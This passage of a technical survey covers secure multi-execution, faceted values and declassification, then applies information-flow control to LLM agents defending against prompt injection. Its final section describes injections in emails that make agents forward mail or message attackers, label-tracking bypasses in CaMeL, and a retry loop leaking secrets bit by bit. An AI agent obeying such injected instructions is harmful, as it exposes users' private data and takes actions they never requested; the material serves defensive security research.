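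2. For each of these labels ℓ, run p on x↓ℓ and keep the outputs labelled ℓ.

If p is noninterfering, E gives the same outputs as p, so the first step finds exactly the levels at which p produces output, and the second step reproduces those outputs. If E takes polynomial time, its output can contain only polynomially many labels, so the procedure runs p only polynomially many times. The procedure is also sound, because two inputs that look the same to an observer lead E to produce the same visible labels, and therefore result in the same runs at the levels this observer can see.

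Running p itself in the first step would be simpler, but it can leak. For example, p might output a public 0 if the input contains no secret item, and nothing otherwise. The low run would print 0 in both cases, but the procedure carries it out only if the ordinary run has a public output, which depends on the secret. The procedure therefore prints 0 if there is no secret item and nothing if there is one, revealing whether the input contains a secret.

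Algehed and Flanagan summarise their result as "transparent enforcement is multi-execution", which is slightly stronger than what they prove. The procedure uses E as it stands, so E need not run anything more than once. But an efficient E would have to solve the central problem of efficient multi-execution, which is to determine where a program will write, without letting hidden data affect the answer. If that problem has no efficient solution, no form of transparent enforcement can be efficient.

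Algehed and Flanagan conjecture that even a mechanism that inspects the code can't be sound, transparent and efficient. They reason that choosing the levels efficiently seems to require an efficient analysis of what the program will do, and no general method can do this exactly for all programs. This makes the conjecture plausible but doesn't prove it, because a mechanism has to be fast only on noninterfering programs that finish quickly, and the impossibility of analysing all programs exactly doesn't directly give a lower bound on the running time for those. They add that lower bounds are typically difficult to prove without a hardness assumption, and suggest starting with a weaker version of the conjecture that includes one. When they returned to the subject in 2021, they cited a proof only for the black-box case.

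They conclude that there is no "easy way out" for existing software, and they recommend better tools for building secure systems from scratch. They still see a use for multi-execution where there are few security levels or where speed matters less, as in software testing. The limit is on the worst case, so a mechanism can still be fast on common programs, and most of the optimisations take advantage of this.

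### Sharing work between views

Faceted values were meant to need fewer executions than SME, but the original version sometimes needs more. Ngo and colleagues give the example of an exchange where three companies bid for advertising space on a website. It has five levels, with one for the public, one for each bidder, and one for the exchange, which sees all bids. SME runs the program five times. The original faceted values work only with sets of principals, so they need three principals to represent the five levels. That gives eight views, including three for pairs of bidders that no observer sees.

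Part of the program checks whether the bids are in ascending order. If they are, bidder 2 has the second-best offer, and the program sets the winner to bidder 2. The real bids are 10, 5 and 7, and the public facet of each is 0.

| Observer | Bids in this view | In ascending order? |
|---|---|---|
| The exchange | 10, 5, 7 | no |
| Bidder 1 | 10, 0, 0 | no |
| Bidder 2 | 0, 5, 0 | no |
| Bidder 3 | 0, 0, 7 | yes |
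| The public | 0, 0, 0 | yes |

The original mechanism evaluates the conditional eight times. Ngo and colleagues first adapt it to the five real levels, which reduces the number of evaluations to five. Their optimised version groups the observers by the answer in the last column. It sets the winner once for bidder 3 and the public together, and skips the assignment once for the other three. A condition is either true or false, so a conditional never has to split into more than two evaluations, however many levels there are.

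To form the groups, the system has to look up the answer for every level, which requires a complete list of levels. The method therefore does not suit systems where new principals can appear at any time. Ngo and colleagues demonstrate the saving by counting evaluations in examples, but they do not measure running times.

Schmitz and colleagues' hybrid of facets and SME, described in the previous section, adds a lot of overhead when it switches a slow conditional to SME, because it then starts a run for every level. They reduce this overhead with faceted secure multi-execution (FSME). When a computation seems not to finish, FSME splits the program into only two executions, and each continues with faceted values. It splits them further only if another computation takes too long.

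Schmitz and colleagues illustrate this with a program that reads a secret number, writes that number plus one to a private file, loops forever if the secret is 42, and then writes a public 0. If the secret is 42, an ordinary faceted run never reaches the public 0. SME does, but it duplicates the whole program from the start. FSME can handle the private file in a single run and split only when it reaches the loop, and it does not need to know all the levels in advance.

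"Faceted Secure Multi Execution" presents Multef, a Haskell library that implements facets, SME and FSME. A single operation determines which of the three a program uses. The paper also describes a file-hosting service, built with Multef, that users can extend with untrusted plug-ins. Its security proofs were checked with the proof assistant Coq.

FSME can behave like a faceted run, like SME or like something in between, which lets developers trade computing time against memory. Algehed, Russo and Flanagan point out in *Optimising Faceted Secure Multi-Execution* (2019) that this doesn't help much if both can grow exponentially with the number of principals.

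### Removing facets that make no difference

Algehed and colleagues propose two ways to reduce both costs. One simplifies faceted values after the program has computed them. For example, multiplying ⟨Alice ? 1 : 0⟩ by ⟨Bob ? 1 : 0⟩ gives a tree with four leaves, three of which are 0:

⟨Alice ? ⟨Bob ? 1 : 0⟩ : ⟨Bob ? 0 : 0⟩⟩

Only observers cleared for both principals see the 1. If a label can be a set of principals, the tree reduces to ⟨{Alice, Bob} ? 1 : 0⟩.

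Other rules simplify the labels themselves. In the part of a tree that only observers cleared for Alice can reach, the label {Alice, Bob} distinguishes the same observers as the label Bob. Replacing it can reveal that two branches are identical:

⟨Alice ? ⟨{Alice, Bob} ? 1 : 2⟩ : ⟨Bob ? 1 : 2⟩⟩ = ⟨Bob ? 1 : 2⟩

Algehed and colleagues proved, using the proof assistant Agda, that such rules do not change what any observer sees. The rules also reduce later work, because a program that uses a value with fewer leaves has fewer cases to compute.

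They tested the simplification on a model of a faceted database like Jacqueline, where each leaf takes up a row. They randomly generated lists of four faceted values, each with two or three leaves and with labels drawn from 15 principals. In one test they added up the four numbers in each list:

| Simplification | Average leaves in the sum | Most leaves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1 | 81 |
| Before adding | 21 | 81 |
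| Before and after adding | 10.7 | 48 |

Without simplification, adding four faceted values with three leaves each gives a result with 81 leaves, because the leaf counts multiply. Simplifying both the inputs and the result helps more than simplifying only the inputs, because the addition creates new redundancy.

In another test, the values were meeting times, and the program checked whether any overlapped. The answer could only be yes or no, so many leaves held the same answer. Simplifying before and after the check left an average of 1.1 leaves and a maximum of 13, so the system could usually store the answer as a plain value.

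These tests measured storage on random data. The simplification took at least quadratic time, and Algehed and colleagues did not measure whether it later saves enough time to make up for this.

### Leaving out views that no output needs

Algehed and colleagues' other method avoids computing unnecessary facets. For instance, if a result will only go to Bob's file, the system does not need to compute Alice's view of it. The programmer adds an annotation specifying which views matter, and the system replaces the others with ⊥, the undefined value.

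One test program was a chat server written with Multef. When Alice connects, the server receives the event ⟨Alice ? "Alice connects" : ⊥⟩, because only Alice may see that she has an open connection. The server keeps its list of connections as a faceted value, which has 2ⁿ leaves after n clients have connected. For each new event, the server then runs its code for exponentially many combinations of views. Almost all of these runs have no effect, because the server can write to a client's channel only in a view that contains no other client's private data.

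The programmer can therefore add one annotation that limits the list of connections to views involving a single client, so the number of useful views grows with n instead of 2ⁿ. In the experiment, each client connected and sent ten messages to a shared channel. The original server's running time grew exponentially, which limited the comparison to ten clients. With the annotation, the time grew polynomially. Memory use was nearly the same in both versions, perhaps because ten clients are too few to show a difference.

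A wrong annotation cannot cause a leak, but it can change the program's behavior, because an observer whose view it omits receives ⊥ instead of the right answer. Algehed and colleagues therefore replace ordinary transparency with "focused transparency", which guarantees unchanged behavior only for the observers that the annotations include. This is enough for the chat server because its annotation keeps every view that can send a message.

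The annotations specify where the program will write, which an automatic mechanism would have to work out for itself. A fixed annotation also avoids the leak in the procedure that chose its runs based on p's ordinary output, because the choice of views does not depend on the secret. However, somebody has to understand the program well enough to write the annotation. In their 2020 paper, Algehed and Flanagan think it unlikely that anyone can automate this for all programs.

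### Switching to a coarser set of levels

A program may have inputs with very detailed labels but need only a few levels for its outputs. In 2021, Algehed and Flanagan showed how to base the number of runs on a coarser set of levels in such cases. They use a pair of functions that mathematicians call a Galois connection. One function, F, translates each original level into a coarse one, and the other, G, translates it back. The two must satisfy this condition for every original level ℓ and coarse level j:

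F(ℓ) ⊑ j if and only if ℓ ⊑ G(j)

Setting j = F(ℓ) makes the left side true, so ℓ ⊑ G(F(ℓ)). Translating a label with F and then G can therefore make it stricter but never looser.

Suppose four principals contribute data to a program whose only output is for people cleared for both Alice and Bob. Two coarse levels are enough:

| Original label | Coarse label | Label after translating back |
|---|---|---|
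| Alice | low | {Alice, Bob} |
| Bob | low | {Alice, Bob} |
| Charlie | high | top |
| Dave | high | top |

If F translates Alice's and Bob's labels to the same coarse level, G must not translate that level back to Alice alone, because that would release Bob's data to her. Translating it to {Alice, Bob} is safe.

The mechanism then runs the program only for the levels in the last column. One run receives Alice's and Bob's data, and the other receives all the data. This takes two runs instead of the 16 that four principals would otherwise require.

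Algehed and Flanagan prove that the mechanism is sound for every Galois connection. It is transparent only for outputs at levels that can appear in the last column. With a single coarse level, for example, the mechanism would run the program once with all the data and keep only the outputs at the top level, so public outputs would disappear even if the program was noninterfering. A bad choice of Galois connection, like a bad choice of annotations, can break a program without making it leak.

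A test of the method used a small Haskell library and a program that added up n numbers from n different principals and labelled the sum with all their names. Ordinary multi-execution took exponential time. With two coarse levels, the time grew linearly, as the program's own running time does, because the mechanism never ran the program more than twice.

A site that compares prices from several online shops needs more than two security levels, because each shop needs its own level for confidential data. The site needs only one more level, for the combined recommendations, so a flat arrangement is enough. The number of runs then grows linearly with the number of shops, whereas a general-purpose labelling system could require exponentially many.

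How many runs can be avoided depends on the levels at which a program may write. Algehed and Flanagan consider a program that, for every pair of inputs, outputs the larger value labelled with the join of the two inputs' labels. If each input belongs to at most one principal, each output belongs to at most two, so ten principals need at most 57 runs instead of 1,024. But if an input may already belong to any group of principals, an output may also belong to any group.

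Algehed and Flanagan prove that every program has a coarsest set of levels that still preserves its behavior, provided that any collection of the original levels has a greatest lower bound. Rounding each label up to the greatest lower bound of all the output levels it may flow to produces this set. For the program that adds up n numbers, this gives the two coarse levels from the experiment. For the unrestricted pairwise program, it changes nothing, because every group can appear on an output, and so no Galois connection can avoid the exponential number of runs in the worst case. Calculating these levels exactly requires knowing every level at which the program could write, and they leave finding good automatic approximations to future research.

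## Programs that must release secrets, and programs that leak

Transparency covers only programs that were already noninterfering, and many useful programs are not. A login page has to tell visitors whether they typed the right password. A payroll office may want to publish the average salary while keeping each salary secret. Here are both as small programs:

```
Program E
1  read the secret password
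2  read the public guess
3  if guess = password:  print "correct"
4  otherwise:            print "wrong"

Program F
1  read the secret salaries
2  print their average
```

Both programs print public output that depends on a secret, so they violate noninterference. Bastys (2016) points out in *Asymmetric Secure Multi-Execution* that even a wrong guess in Program E reveals something, because the visitor learns that the guess is not the password.

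Under SME, the low run prints the answers, and it has only default values to work with. Suppose that the default password is an empty text and that the real salaries are 40,000, 50,000 and 90,000:

| | Normal execution | SME |
|---|---|---|
| Program E, right password | "correct" | "wrong" |
| Program E, wrong password | "wrong" | "wrong" |
| Program E, empty guess | "wrong" | "correct" |
| Program F, default salary 0 | 60,000 | 0 |
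| Program F, default salary 45,000 | 60,000 | 45,000 |

All these answers have the right form, and no error message appears. Readers might question an average salary of 0, but not one of 45,000, so a realistic default makes the mistake harder to notice.

In Algehed and Flanagan's version of multi-execution, which has no defaults, Program F would divide by zero. The public would get no average, but the fault would be visible.

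The payroll office might not notice the wrong average either. If Program F also saved its result to a private file, the high run would write the correct 60,000 there. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld note that outputs at the highest level stay the same even for leaking programs, at least if the program reads no further input.

### Silent correction or a visible stop

Silent correction keeps the program running, which matters for systems that must stay available. It also avoids the leak that stopping can cause, as when the no-sensitive-upgrade monitor stopped Program B only for large balances. Hsu, Oliveira da Costa and colleagues (2025) make both points in *Gray-box runtime enforcement of hyperproperties* and add that stopping can interrupt harmless runs. In their example, an advertisement on a login page can change the address that receives the user's login data. A tool that halts the page at every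 such change also halts it when the advertisement supplies the correct address.

SME corrects leaks silently, so nobody learns about the fault. Zanarini and colleagues object that users cannot tell whether an unexpected result comes from a bug or from the enforcement.

The better choice depends on whose program it is. If a stranger's advertising script sends nonsense to its own server, the user loses nothing, and the page should keep working. But a payroll office would probably prefer no average to a wrong one. During testing, stopping the program does little harm, because developers can use invented secrets.

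Comparing the public outputs of the two runs can reveal a leak without stopping the low run. Ngo, Massacci and colleagues show in *Runtime Enforcement of Security Policies on Black Box Reactive Programs* that one comparison run per input is enough to expose any leaking program on at least one input. Suppose inputs x and y look the same to the public but lead to different public outputs. Both inputs have the same low run, whose output can match at most one of those outputs, so the comparison finds a difference on x or y. The result assumes that the program always responds in finite time.

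However, a leak does not show up on every input. In Program E, the runs agree on almost every wrong guess and differ when the guess is right, so a developer who tests only wrong passwords may never see an alarm. The alarms also depend on the secret, and anyone who could watch them would learn which guess was right. The alarm log therefore needs the same protection as the password.

Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's system freezes the high run after a mismatch, which prevents a leak but also stops the private outputs. They suggest letting the high run continue as in ordinary SME. They expect this to be secure but do not prove it.

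For Programs E and F, an alarm would only report what they are meant to do. They need declassification, the deliberate release of a secret. Declassification is difficult under SME because the low run has no secret to release, and giving it the real salaries would let it publish all of them. The counterpart of declassification for integrity is endorsement, which accepts untrusted data as trusted and matters for the agents in the next section.

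### Release channels

Rafnsson and Sabelfeld pass the released value from the high run to the low run. The programmer marks the release with a command:

```
1  read the secret salaries
2  average = declassify(average of the salaries, from H to L)
3  print average
```

On line 2, each run sends its value to a release channel and then reads a value back. This channel connects the program only to the SME mechanism. The high run sends 60,000, and the low run sends 0, which it computed from the defaults. The mechanism discards the 0 and gives 60,000 to the low run, which prints it on line 3.

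The low run must never wait for the high run, so it receives a default value if it reaches line 2 first. Under Devriese and Piessens's schedule, which finishes the low run first, the program would never release the real average. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld instead use schedules that keep the high run ahead. They prove transparency for programs that release secrets only through these commands and whose public behavior, including its timing, does not otherwise depend on secrets.

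Releasing one secret does not leak another secret that the program checks first. Suppose a program is allowed to release Bob's number to the public, but does so only if a secret of Alice's is true. The public run checks a default value instead of Alice's secret before reaching the release command, so the public learns nothing about her secret.

Releasing secrets takes more care with faceted values, because one run handles both views. According to Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, Austin and Flanagan allow a release only if trusted code performs it and untrusted data has not influenced it. In Jeeves and Jacqueline, the policies attached to the data determine which facet is used.

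In Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's system, the policy author lists the permitted releases between levels, such as "from H to L". Rafnsson and Sabelfeld prove that, for every program and every such list, the public outputs depend only on public data and on data from levels the list allows the program to release. If the list is empty, this guarantee is ordinary noninterference.

With only two levels, permitting declassification from H to L removes almost all of this guarantee. A hostile version of Program F could declassify every salary in turn. Boloşteanu and Garg object in *Asymmetric Secure Multi-Execution with Declassification* (2016) that the theorem then allows the program to release any function of the secrets.

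The mechanism is somewhat stricter than the theorem. If a program declassifies one secret and prints another directly, the low run prints a default value in place of the second. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld extended their model in 2016 to cover where in a program secrets may be released. But the programmer still chooses what to release, so the method suits code that the user trusts.

### Policies outside the program

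*Stateful Declassification Policies for Event-Driven Programs* (Vanhoef, De Groef and colleagues, 2014) moves the choice of what to release into a separate policy, so that users can run untrusted scripts. It compares two scripts on a web page. One sends every key press to an attacker. The other reports only whether the user ever pressed a certain shortcut key, and does so when the user leaves the page. Noninterference forbids both, although the second script collects a common and fairly harmless kind of usage statistic.

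The policy author writes two functions, one of which is the projection function, which determines what the low run receives for each event. For example, it can round the user's location, so that the low run requests a map of the region while the high run displays the exact position. It can also hide an event completely.

The release function can remember past events and release a summary of them. Vanhoef and colleagues use one to release the average position of every 100 mouse clicks. Adapted to salaries, it looks like this:

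```
count = 0, sum = 0
for each salary x:
    count = count + 1
    sum = sum + x
    if count = 100:
        release sum / 100
        count = 0, sum = 0
```

The script still needs a declassify command where it uses the summary. Without one, the shortcut script reports 0 even if the user pressed the key, because its low run never receives the key press. With the command, the low run reads the latest value the policy released.

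Vanhoef and colleagues do not have to trust these commands. A hostile script that tries to declassify each salary gets the latest average every time. They prove that, whatever the script does, two sequences of events produce the same public outputs if they give the low run the same projected events and released values. The proof assumes that the script finishes handling each event, and a script that loops forever can leak one more bit.

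The theorem does not guarantee that the policy is sensible. If the policy allows a program to release the average of 100 salaries, someone who knows 99 of them can calculate the last one.

If the policy uses only projections, a script is noninterfering when its public outputs depend on secret events only through what the policy projects. Such scripts keep their behavior without code changes, provided that applying the projection twice gives the same result as applying it once, as with rounding. This condition matters because a script that rounds the location itself will round the low run's copy again. For release functions, the programmer must also put the commands in the right places and compute exactly the value that the policy releases. If the policy rounds to three decimal places and the script to one, SME changes the script's output.

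Vanhoef and colleagues built this into the FlowFox browser. Handling an event took about 0.14 milliseconds, and a declassify command took 5.5 microseconds. They do not expect users to write policies. Browsers could offer common ones, such as rounding the location, and website owners could supply the rest.

It can be hard to work out what a policy releases, because the policy is itself a program. A policy also cannot express some rules. For example, it cannot release all key presses except those that go into a credit card form, because only the page's own code determines which form that is.

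### A different program for the public run

Boloşteanu and Garg found that a low run may not work correctly with the values a policy supplies. For example, it might crash if it needs a full tax return but receives only an income, or it might apply the policy's calculation a second time.

Their policy for averaging mouse clicks shows the second problem. At every click, it gives the low run the latest average of ten clicks, which starts at 0. If the first ten clicks have an average coordinate of 300, the low run receives 0 nine times and then 300 once. An unmodified script that averages its own inputs would report 30 instead of 300.

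Asymmetric SME therefore uses a second program, called the low slice, for the low run. In this example, the low slice would report the value it receives with every tenth click. The high run still executes the original program.

The policy is a small program with its own memory. It updates this memory after every input and output, determines whether to reveal to the low run that an input occurred, and computes the value to release. Because the policy tracks outputs, it can let the program it governs make limited choices about what to release. In one example, a server process may release the data of only one of Alice, Bob and Charlie. The process sends its choice as a private output, and the policy then withholds the other two people's data.

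Boloşteanu and Garg prove that the policy holds even if the low slice is wrong or malicious, because the slice receives only what the policy releases. Private outputs are always the same as in a normal execution. Public outputs are also the same if the low slice is correct, meaning that it produces the original program's public outputs from the released values.

They also prove that every program that complies with its policy has a correct low slice. Such a program's public outputs depend only on the released values, so a low slice can store the values released so far and, whenever a new one arrives, produce whatever public output the original program would add. The proof does not provide a practical way to write this slice. Bastys constructs one automatically when the policy withholds some inputs completely. The method uses a type system to find which results depend on the missing inputs,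 so it needs the program's code, which ordinary SME does not.

### Enforcing other properties with several runs

Noninterference is one of several properties that compare a program's possible runs. *MAP-REDUCE Runtime Enforcement of Information Flow Policies* (Ngo, Massacci and Gadyatskaya, 2013) turned SME into a configurable framework. Its MAP component distributes inputs to copies of the program, and its REDUCE component collects their outputs. Two tables specify, for each copy and channel, whether the copy may trigger a real input or output and whether it works with real values or defaults. A user can change the tables and the two components' short programs to enforce noninterference or one of two related properties, removal of inputs and deletion of inputs. *Programmable enforcement framework of information flow policies* (Ngo and Massacci) added non-deducibility, which roughly requires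 that public observations never rule out any secret input.

Ngo, Massacci and colleagues asked which properties black-box enforcement can handle in general. They prove that it can enforce only "hypersafety" properties, whose violations always show up in a finite set of finite observations. The number of runs needed to show a violation varies:

| Property | Runs needed to show a violation |
|---|---|
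| The program never sends data after reading a file | 1 |
| Noninterference | 2 |
| The program never reveals all k parts of a secret, even across several runs | k |

Their general mechanism runs the program on the real input and on a finite set of other inputs. If the outputs together violate the property, it replaces the real output with a permitted one.

These corrections have to be consistent across inputs. Suppose the property requires opposite outputs for the inputs 0 and 1, and a program always outputs 0. A naive mechanism that receives 0 would detect that the input 1 also gives 0, and change the output to 1. It would do the same if it received 1, so the corrected program would always output 1 and still violate the property.

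Ngo, Massacci and colleagues solve this by ordering the inputs and comparing each output with the corrected outputs for earlier inputs. The output for 0 then stays 0, and only the output for 1 changes. They prove that this works for every hypersafety property that at least one program satisfies, provided an algorithm can decide whether a set of observations is still acceptable. The proof assumes that programs always respond, so the impossibility results about termination do not apply. In general, the mechanism may have to check all earlier inputs, so it is practical only for properties that need few comparisons, such as noninterference, which needs one.

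Some properties fall outside this class because they require that another run exists. Hsu and colleagues use one for the login page because they have no list of safe addresses: any address the page uses must also occur in some run without advertisements. According to them, SME and faceted values would treat this as a requirement on all pairs of runs, which is too strict if the page can legitimately use several addresses.

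Their alternative analyzes a model of the program in advance and computes which steps to allow. At runtime, it skips a forbidden step, such as the advertisement's change of address, and lets the page continue. It runs no extra copies of the program, and it slowed programs by 3.5% to 28% in their experiments. The guarantee holds only for programs that match the model, whereas SME needs no model.

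## Agents whose planner never reads untrusted data

An AI agent carries out a user's request with a language model that chooses tool calls, such as reading an inbox or making a payment. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in an email or web page that can make the agent reveal private data or take actions the user never asked for.

This violates integrity because untrusted text changes actions that only the user's request should determine. One family of defences hides untrusted text from the model that chooses the actions, which is roughly half of what SME does.

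### One request through two models

Simon Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern in 2023. It divides the agent between two language models and ordinary software, which *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls the orchestrator. One model, the planner, receives the user's request and chooses the tool calls, but never reads untrusted content. The other, the quarantined model, reads untrusted content but cannot call tools. The orchestrator stores the quarantined model's answers and gives the planner only a handle for each one. The planner can pass a handle as an argument to a tool, and the orchestrator replaces it with the real value when it makes the call.

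FIDES, an agent design from Microsoft, combines this pattern with labels for secrecy and integrity. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, trace several office tasks through it. One of them, slightly adapted, is "Summarize my three latest emails and send the summary to Dana":

| The planner's call | What FIDES does |
|---|---|
| read_emails(3) | stores the emails as untrusted and returns the handle #emails |
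| query_llm("Summarize", #emails) | gives the emails to the quarantined model, stores its answer as untrusted and returns the handle #summary |
| send_message("Dana", #summary) | checks the policy, replaces #summary with the text and sends it |

Suppose one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the user's mail to an outside address. The quarantined model may follow it, but it has no tools, so it can only return a bad summary. The planner never reads the instruction and still sends one message, to Dana. The pattern does not prevent the attacker from controlling what that message contains.

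FIDES hides a value only if its label is stricter than the label of what the planner has already read. In a list of bank transactions, for example, the planner might see the amounts and dates but only handles for the subject lines. The planner can also open a handle, but its context then becomes untrusted and the policy blocks most consequential calls after that.

CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, has the planner write the whole task as a Python program in advance. The planner sees only the user's request and a description of the tools. For the same request, it might write:

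```
emails  = read_emails(3)
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarize", emails)
send_message("Dana", summary)
```

An interpreter runs the program, tracks which data each value depends on, and checks a policy before each tool call. Untrusted data can influence which branch runs but cannot add calls that the planner did not write. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity.

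Both designs need the policy check because isolating the planner protects only the choice of calls. Suppose the user asks the agent to send a summary to the address in the latest email. The planner has the quarantined model extract the address and passes on its handle without reading it, but an attacker may have written the address. A FIDES policy can therefore require a trusted recipient while allowing untrusted text in the message.

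### A trusted run without an untrusted one

Costa and colleagues describe FIDES in terms of labels, so the following comparison with SME is an interpretation and not a claim of theirs.

When SME uses the levels "trusted" and "untrusted", its trusted run receives a default value in place of each untrusted input and produces all the trusted outputs. An isolated planner works in much the same way, with a handle as the default value. The handle is the same whatever the attacker wrote, so the attacker's text cannot change the planner's choices.

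This works only if the handle, like any default, does not depend on the hidden data. If the planner receives one handle for each email that matches a search, the number of handles reveals how many emails matched, and an attacker can change that number by sending more matching emails. *Trident* (2026), which presents another agent of this type, treats list lengths, optional fields and ordering as information that its monitor must either hide or count.

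The similarity ends with the untrusted outputs. SME would run the whole agent a second time with the real emails. An agent with an isolated planner has no such run, only a quarantined model that computes single values, and those values go back into calls that the planner chose:

| | SME | Isolated planner |
|---|---|---|
| In place of untrusted input | a default value | a handle |
| Work on the real untrusted data | a second run of the whole program | separate questions to the quarantined model |
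| Trusted outputs | contain no untrusted data | may contain untrusted values as arguments |
| Labels | on input and output channels | on every stored value |

Under SME, a message to Dana that counts as a trusted output would come entirely from the trusted run. It would summarize the default input, perhaps as "There are no emails", which is secure but useless. The orchestrator instead inserts the real summary, so one tool call combines a trusted decision with untrusted content. Some rule has to determine which combinations are acceptable, and this requires label checks, which SME does not need inside the program.

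A handle and its stored value also resemble a faceted value, because the planner receives the handle and the tool receives the stored value. But a faceted system would send only the trusted facet to a trusted channel. When the orchestrator sends the untrusted value there, it endorses that value, whether or not the design uses the term.

### Program A in CaMeL's interpreter

Because the tool calls use real values, security depends on accurate labels. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's label tracking blocks the obvious leak, an email sent inside a branch that tests a secret balance.

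Program A gets around this protection because CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the branch the program takes. With a balance of 900, "rich" therefore stays public and the email goes out. Garby and colleagues also found that the interpreter treats an untrusted value as trusted once a program inserts it into a string.

SME would block Program A's leak, because the run that sends the public email never receives the real balance. In principle, SME could run the programs that CaMeL's planner writes, treating each tool as a channel. It would have to repeat many calls to the quarantined model, and a legitimate request to send private data to someone else would need one of the declassification methods from the previous section.

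A second leak in CaMeL lies outside the interpreter. If the policy blocks a program, an ordinary Python loop lets the planner try again, and CaMeL does not track the information that reaches this loop. Whether the policy blocks a program can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit, and repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret. SME does not block programs this way, but a similar loop around it would leak if it restarted the program whenever the high run crashed.

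An attacker cannot directly insert Program A into CaMeL, because the planner writes the program before it reads any untrusted data. But the planner may write risky code for an innocent reason. When a user asked CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the planner sometimes wrote a loop with a case for each tool. Whoever wrote the file could then choose the agent's actions. In Garby and colleagues' tests, these attacks succeeded when the policy checks were off.

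Labels can also get lost when one agent passes data to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up an orchestrating agent that asks a database agent for information on job applicants, then a notification agent to send a summary to Julie. All three run CaMeL, without policies on data. The orchestrating agent receives an attacker's instruction from the database as untrusted data, and its program inserts that data into the request to the notification agent. The notification agent treats the request as coming from its user, so its planner reads the injected instruction and adds an email to the attacker.

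SME has a similar weakness. Devriese and Piessens had to assume that secret output never returns through a public channel, and here untrusted output returns as trusted input. Peters-Gill and colleagues fix the problem by sending instructions between agents separately from untrusted values. On their multi-agent benchmark, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, in 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL on its own, and in none with the fix.

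### What the designs guarantee

Costa and colleagues prove that the label tracking behind FIDES can enforce "explicit secrecy", which is weaker than noninterference. Explicit secrecy requires each sequence of steps the agent might take to have the same public effects whatever the secrets are. The secrets may still influence which sequence the agent takes, so an observer may learn something from the order of the tool calls. They consider full noninterference too restrictive because it would essentially forbid public actions after the agent has read anything secret.

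Garby and colleagues prove a stronger result for LLMbda, their programming language for agents. The result covers every program in the language, including agents that generate and run code, and it places no conditions on how the language model behaves. Because a language model's answers are random, the theorem is about probabilities. For each input, let μ assign a probability to every result an observer can see. These probabilities may sum to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the program does not finish.

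The theorem says that if two inputs look the same to the observer, their distributions μ and ν are compatible. This means that there is a third distribution ω, with a total of at most 1, such that

μ(r) ≤ ω(r) and ν(r) ≤ ω(r) for every result r.

Suppose a program prints "yes" with probability 0.5 for one secret and "no" with probability 0.5 for another, and otherwise never finishes. The two distributions are compatible because ω can give each word a probability of 0.5. If the program printed its word with probability 0.6, the probabilities in ω would have to add up to 1.2, so the theorem rules out such a program. The difference between μ and ν, measured as half the sum of |μ(r) − ν(r)|, is at most the average probability of not finishing. If the program always finishes, the distributions must be identical.

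The proof uses an idea close to SME's low run. Garby and colleagues define an alternative way to run a program. It skips any computation as soon as the label shows that the observer may not see it, and continues with an empty value. This run cannot depend on hidden data, so it gives the same distribution for both inputs. It also produces each visible result at least as often as the real program does, so its distribution can serve as ω. SME actually executes its low run, whereas LLMbda's alternative run is used only in the proof.

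Garby and colleagues checked the theorem with the proof assistant Lean. The same Lean code runs the agent, so there is no separate implementation of the interpreter that could introduce faults.

### Counting the attacker's influence

LLMbda guarantees that untrusted data cannot affect trusted results unless the program endorses the data, though it can still affect whether the program finishes. *Trident* allows some influence but limits how much. It divides the agent into a planner, a quarantined model and a third model that writes the policy for each task before the agent reads any untrusted data.

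The planner may ask the quarantined model questions with a fixed set of possible answers. A question with n possible answers uses log₂ n bits of an influence budget β. Messages about whether a call succeeded can also reveal untrusted data, and each uses one bit of a feedback budget σ. Free text has no fixed set of possible values, so the planner receives only a handle to it.

In one example, a user asks the agent to handle a caterer's email forwarded by the user's manager. The planner requests two answers about the email: whether it contains an invoice (1 bit) and which of three approved vendors sent it (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits). The attacker can choose among 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of answers, but cannot give the planner an account number. The payment rule accepts only an account from the trusted vendor records, and it sets a maximum amount because the amount comes from the email.

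The main theorem generalises this count. If the trusted inputs, the user's decisions and all random choices are fixed, the attacker's text can lead to at most 2^(β+σ) observable traces, which are sequences of planner proposals, replies and executed calls. This bound holds because the attacker's text can affect the trace only through the answers that count towards the budgets. If both budgets are zero, only one trace is possible, so the agent's plan satisfies noninterference.

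A trace does not include the contents of handles, so even at zero budget an attacker could change the amount on an invoice. On a benchmark of tasks that depend on untrusted content, the median run used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 bits of feedback, depending on the model, and 24 bits allow more than 16 million traces. The bound does not rule out harm, since one bit is enough to select a harmful action that the policy permits. A second theorem therefore guarantees that every executed call satisfies a basic policy that neither the agent nor the user can change.

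Trident does not use labels to track the planner's choices, because doing so would cause label creep. In an ordinary program, a branch on untrusted data eventually ends, but an agent that replans after every observation never leaves the branch, so every later action would count as untrusted. Trident still puts integrity labels on tool arguments, but its guarantees do not cover secrecy.

### Comparing an agent with one that ignores injections

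Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, argues that noninterference is the wrong standard for many useful agents. For example, a calendar assistant might tell anyone who requests a meeting when its user is free. It reveals private data to strangers by design, so it violates noninterference even if it never obeys an injection.

Dongol's framework, PlanTERS, instead compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted content. The agent leaks if an attacker can tell two secrets apart by sending the same input with either secret and observing different results. The agent is relatively secure if, for every such pair of secrets, the attacker could also tell them apart with some input to the reference agent.

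The calendar assistant is still relatively secure if an injection makes it send the calendar, because a genuine meeting request would have revealed the same information. It is insecure if the injection also makes it send a password reset code, because no email would make the reference agent reveal the code.

The standard is lenient when the reference agent lets a stranger guess a secret and answers only whether the guess was right. An injection that reveals the whole secret then counts as relatively secure, because the stranger could tell any two secrets apart with a suitable guess. Dongol also defines a stricter version that excludes this case by fixing the reference agent's input before the secrets are known.

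Dongol applied the criterion to three small dual-LLM agents. Each asks its quarantined model a question about a stranger's email and the user's private notes:

| Agent | Result |
|---|---|
| Sends the answer without any label checks | leaks, because an injection can make the model quote the notes |
| Labels the answer as private and blocks it | secure however the quarantined model behaves, but the honest reply never goes out either |
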